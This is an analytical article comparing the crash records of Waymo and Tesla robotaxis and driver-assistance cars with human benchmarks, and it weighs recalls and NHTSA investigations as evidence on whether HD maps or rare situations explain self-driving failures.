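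The two comparisons use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues assume 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets, which probably explains much of the gap. But Teoh and colleagues also counted fewer of Waymo's own crashes, so they still found a large reduction in San Francisco, with 76% fewer injury crashes compared with Waymo's figure of 90%.

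Earlier studies agree. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports its main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo's cars are newer than most, which might explain part of their advantage. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), checked this over 25.3 million miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

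Empty cars matter more, because a robotaxi on its way to a pick-up has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes that met a common severity threshold. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes and 66% of the human drivers', but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had an occupant. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is on board, and its crashes with airbag deployment are down by as much as its injury crashes.

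The kinds of crash that Waymo avoids fit the case for maps, but they fit other explanations just as well. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. HD maps store most of their information about junctions. But people also run red lights and look at their phones at junctions, and a computer with good sensors and no map wouldn't do that either. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. In the IIHS sample, the other vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind in 13 of the 15 two-vehicle crashes of this type.

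### Tesla's supervised and unsupervised miles

Tesla's figures come from robotaxis with nobody supervising, robotaxis with a safety monitor, and customers' cars with a driver at the wheel. On an earnings call in July 2026, its AI chief said the unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). If "notable" includes any injury, that record can be compared with the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, ordinary drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over the same distance and have a 29% chance of having none. Tesla's record is therefore encouraging, but it is weak evidence that its unsupervised robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

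Tesla's robotaxis with safety monitors crashed 14 times in roughly 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or once every 57,000 miles, according to an Electrek estimate given in Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. The article puts Waymo at one crash every 98,000 miles. With only 14 crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from about one in 34,000 miles to one in 105,000, so chance alone could just about explain the difference from Waymo. But as Jacobs points out in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, the monitors were there to prevent crashes, and the record might have been worse without them.

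Dagens also compares the 57,000 miles with Tesla's figure of one minor crash every 229,000 miles for an average American driver, and concludes that the robotaxis crash four times as often. That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that most drivers never report. The software also didn't cause all of the crashes. In one, the robotaxi was stationary when it and a bus collided. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two others that happened while a remote worker was driving, one into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade.

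Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in about two months. We can't calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

Crash counts are far larger for supervised driving. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis of federal data, counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance between January and September 2026. Non-highway crashes had risen by 186% in a year, and Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than mileage. Tesla claims its system has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. Both figures cover the software and a person together, so neither shows how the car would perform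 alone.

### Why the comparison can't isolate the map

Even if Tesla published mileage and crashes as fully as Waymo does, the two fleets would differ in far more than their maps.

| | Waymo robotaxis | Tesla robotaxis | Tesla customers' cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored map | HD map | Navigation map; Tesla hasn't confirmed anything more detailed | Navigation map |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Mainly cameras | Mainly cameras |
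| Human help | Remote advice | Some have monitors; remote staff can drive | A driver who must supervise |
| Where the miles come from | Surface streets in five metropolitan areas | Parts of a few cities | Any road, including motorways |
| Published mileage | By city | Occasional totals | Totals for city and highway |
| Crash descriptions | Mostly public | Redacted until 2026 | Heavily redacted |

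Any one of the differences in the first four rows could produce a large difference in crash rates. Lidar or the choice of streets may explain more of Waymo's record than the map does. An HD map also isn't enough to make a fleet safe. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, used HD maps and lidar too. It stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have been reported to the police, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate because they didn't have Cruise's mileage.

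### Fatal crashes

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, a distance in which Waymo's cars were in none. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of the same record.

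Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo's safety page lists three crashes with a serious injury or a death but doesn't separate the two. If all three were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. If none were fatal, such a fleet would match that record less than 1% of the time. The count may rise because Waymo waits for the police report before putting a crash in this category.

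Waymo has other evidence, though it comes from its own simulations. Its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. None of this evidence covers freeways, where speeds are higher and Waymo says it has driven few miles.

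The public evidence on Tesla is even more limited. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found federal filings on three more fatal crashes in which the company's software was reportedly on. Redactions hide much of what happened, and the software being on doesn't mean it caused the crashes.

### Waymo's recalls

Recalls record some of the dangerous behaviour that crash rates miss because it happened not to hurt anyone. Two of Waymo's earlier recalls involved fixed objects. One followed a May 2024 crash in which an empty car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo changed both its software and its map, which had lacked the hard edge of the alley. The other, in 2025, followed a series of minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

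**School buses.** In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped, or began to, and then drove on while the arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an update that changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and a feature meant to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles made the car move off. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations in seven weeks, but to no collisions.

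In November, Waymo updated all its cars to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the company said it had fixed the problem. In one, a pupil was still in the road. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations it knew of happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

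IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that widespread power cuts hit San Francisco in December 2025, and Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. One dark traffic signal is a fairly ordinary fault, but a power cut darkens many at once, and if cars stop to ask remote staff for help, they all join the same queue.

**Flooding.** On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph limit. The software had detected the water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software could slow the car without stopping it at a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA notes in its acknowledgement that Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps as an interim remedy. Waymo also said it was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur.

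**Road works.** In April 2026 Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway road works six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the road works, or both. Waymo changed the software in June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

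The problem came back, with 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country.

On 8 May 2026 a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car had recognised the hand signal correctly but stopped responding to it once the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating its software in November.

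### Investigations of Tesla

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. According to *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by Sina Auto, the agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light. The agency also planned to examine how the cars behave at level crossings, after senators complained of a growing number of near misses. The investigation was a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a recall.

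Drivers were still reporting trouble at crossings the following summer. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, relays one driver's account of a car on a recent software version that failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns how Tesla's FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust. The agency raised it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, in March 2026. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says it covers nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. The software didn't detect in time that visibility had become too poor for its cameras. Tesla's later update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

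NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, with three videos, alleging that the robotaxis drive too fast near schools. The agency opened a review in October 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition.

| Failure | Kind of rarity | Could a map hold the fact? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: pole in an alley | Place-bound | Yes, but the map lacked the alley's hard edge | Software and map |
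| Waymo: gates and chains | Often place-bound | Partly: the gate, not whether it is shut | Software |
| Waymo: school buses | Common sight | No | Stopping for the bus took priority; violations continued |
| Waymo: San Francisco power cut | Transient | Partly: where the signals are | No recall |
| Waymo: flooded lane | Transient | Partly: places that often flood | Weather limits and maps, as an interim measure |
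| Waymo: freeway road works | Transient, though some were planned | Yes for planned closures, once somebody enters them | Software; later, no freeway driving |
| Waymo: police officer | Transient | No | Software |
| Tesla: red lights | Common sight | Partly: the light's position, not its colour | Under investigation from October 2025 |
| Tesla: level crossings | Place-bound | Yes: the crossing, not the train | Part of the same investigation |
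| Tesla: glare, fog and dust | Sensing condition | No: most of the danger is other traffic | An update relevant to three of nine crashes |
| Tesla: school zones | Place-bound, at set times | Yes: the zone and its hours | Petition under review |

### Did maps prevent failures at fixed places?

If HD maps do what their supporters claim, a fleet that uses them should seldom fail at permanent features, and most of its failures should involve things that come and go. Waymo's failures in the table mostly fit this pattern. The clearest exception is the pole, where the map was incomplete. Tesla's failures include some at traffic lights, level crossings and school zones, which are all permanent features.

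This evidence is weaker than it looks because recalls list failures and leave out the junctions that either fleet handled well. The Tesla investigation covers 2.88 million cars that people drive almost anywhere, while Waymo has about 4,500 in selected cities, so Tesla's cars meet far more level crossings. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, and a map can't show that a light has turned red.

The level-crossing case is the strongest one for storing information, but a navigation map would be enough if it marked the crossings, as it would for school zones if it included each zone's hours. These cases support storing certain facts more than they support a full HD map.

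Waymo's failures in Phoenix count against its use of stored information. The freeway closures there were planned, according to SelfDrivingCars360's report on Waymo's filing, so the company could have entered them in its map beforehand. Either it didn't, or the cars drove in anyway. In San Antonio, by contrast, changing the map was part of the interim remedy, and it worked before better software was ready. But a company without HD maps could have closed the same roads in its navigation map.

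### Were the failures rare?

Stopped school buses and red lights are everyday sights, so these failures are hard to square with the claim that rare situations hold self-driving cars back. The same is true of a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries, and that Waymo argues an attentive human would have hit the child harder. Waymo may be right, but children running into the road are one of the first hazards learner drivers hear about.

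Defenders of the bottleneck claim can reply that the combination of circumstances was uncommon, even though the bus was ordinary. The car had to stop for a bus and then calculate that it was in the way. Waymo's filing partly supports this reply, because the feature that caused the trouble had done no harm until the update changed the predictions around it. Ordinary things can combine into something unusual, as in Koopman's example of a pedestrian leaning on a stop sign post.

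Such a failure can also be rare per encounter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Waymo's cars in one city meet 200 stopped school buses a day and illegally pass one in 500. They would break the law about once every two or three days, yet a test of 200 encounters would have a 67% chance of including no violations.

But the same numbers show that rarity wasn't much of an obstacle here. In 15 school days, Waymo's cars would have the 3,000 encounters needed to show a failure rate below 0.1%. A company might wait years for enough examples like the mounted police officer or the sofa, but Waymo had plenty with school buses, and the violations still continued after the fix. Almost any failure looks rare when described in enough detail, so the reply explains something only if the company can name the combination and count how often it occurs.

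The crash involving the police officer fits the bottleneck claim much better, because it required an officer directing traffic, cross-traffic that hid the officer at the wrong moment, and a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction. The flood also fits fairly well. Road works are harder to classify because they are common on American freeways but were still fairly new to Waymo, which had driven few freeway miles. The 13 incidents before the first recall happened on only three days, so they were fewer than 13 separate surprises. Seven cars made the same mistake on a single day because they all ran the same software.

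In the school-bus, flood and police-officer cases, Waymo's cars detected the bus, the water or the hand signal but then did the wrong thing. Training the classifier on more examples or giving the cars a more accurate map of the road wouldn't have corrected that.
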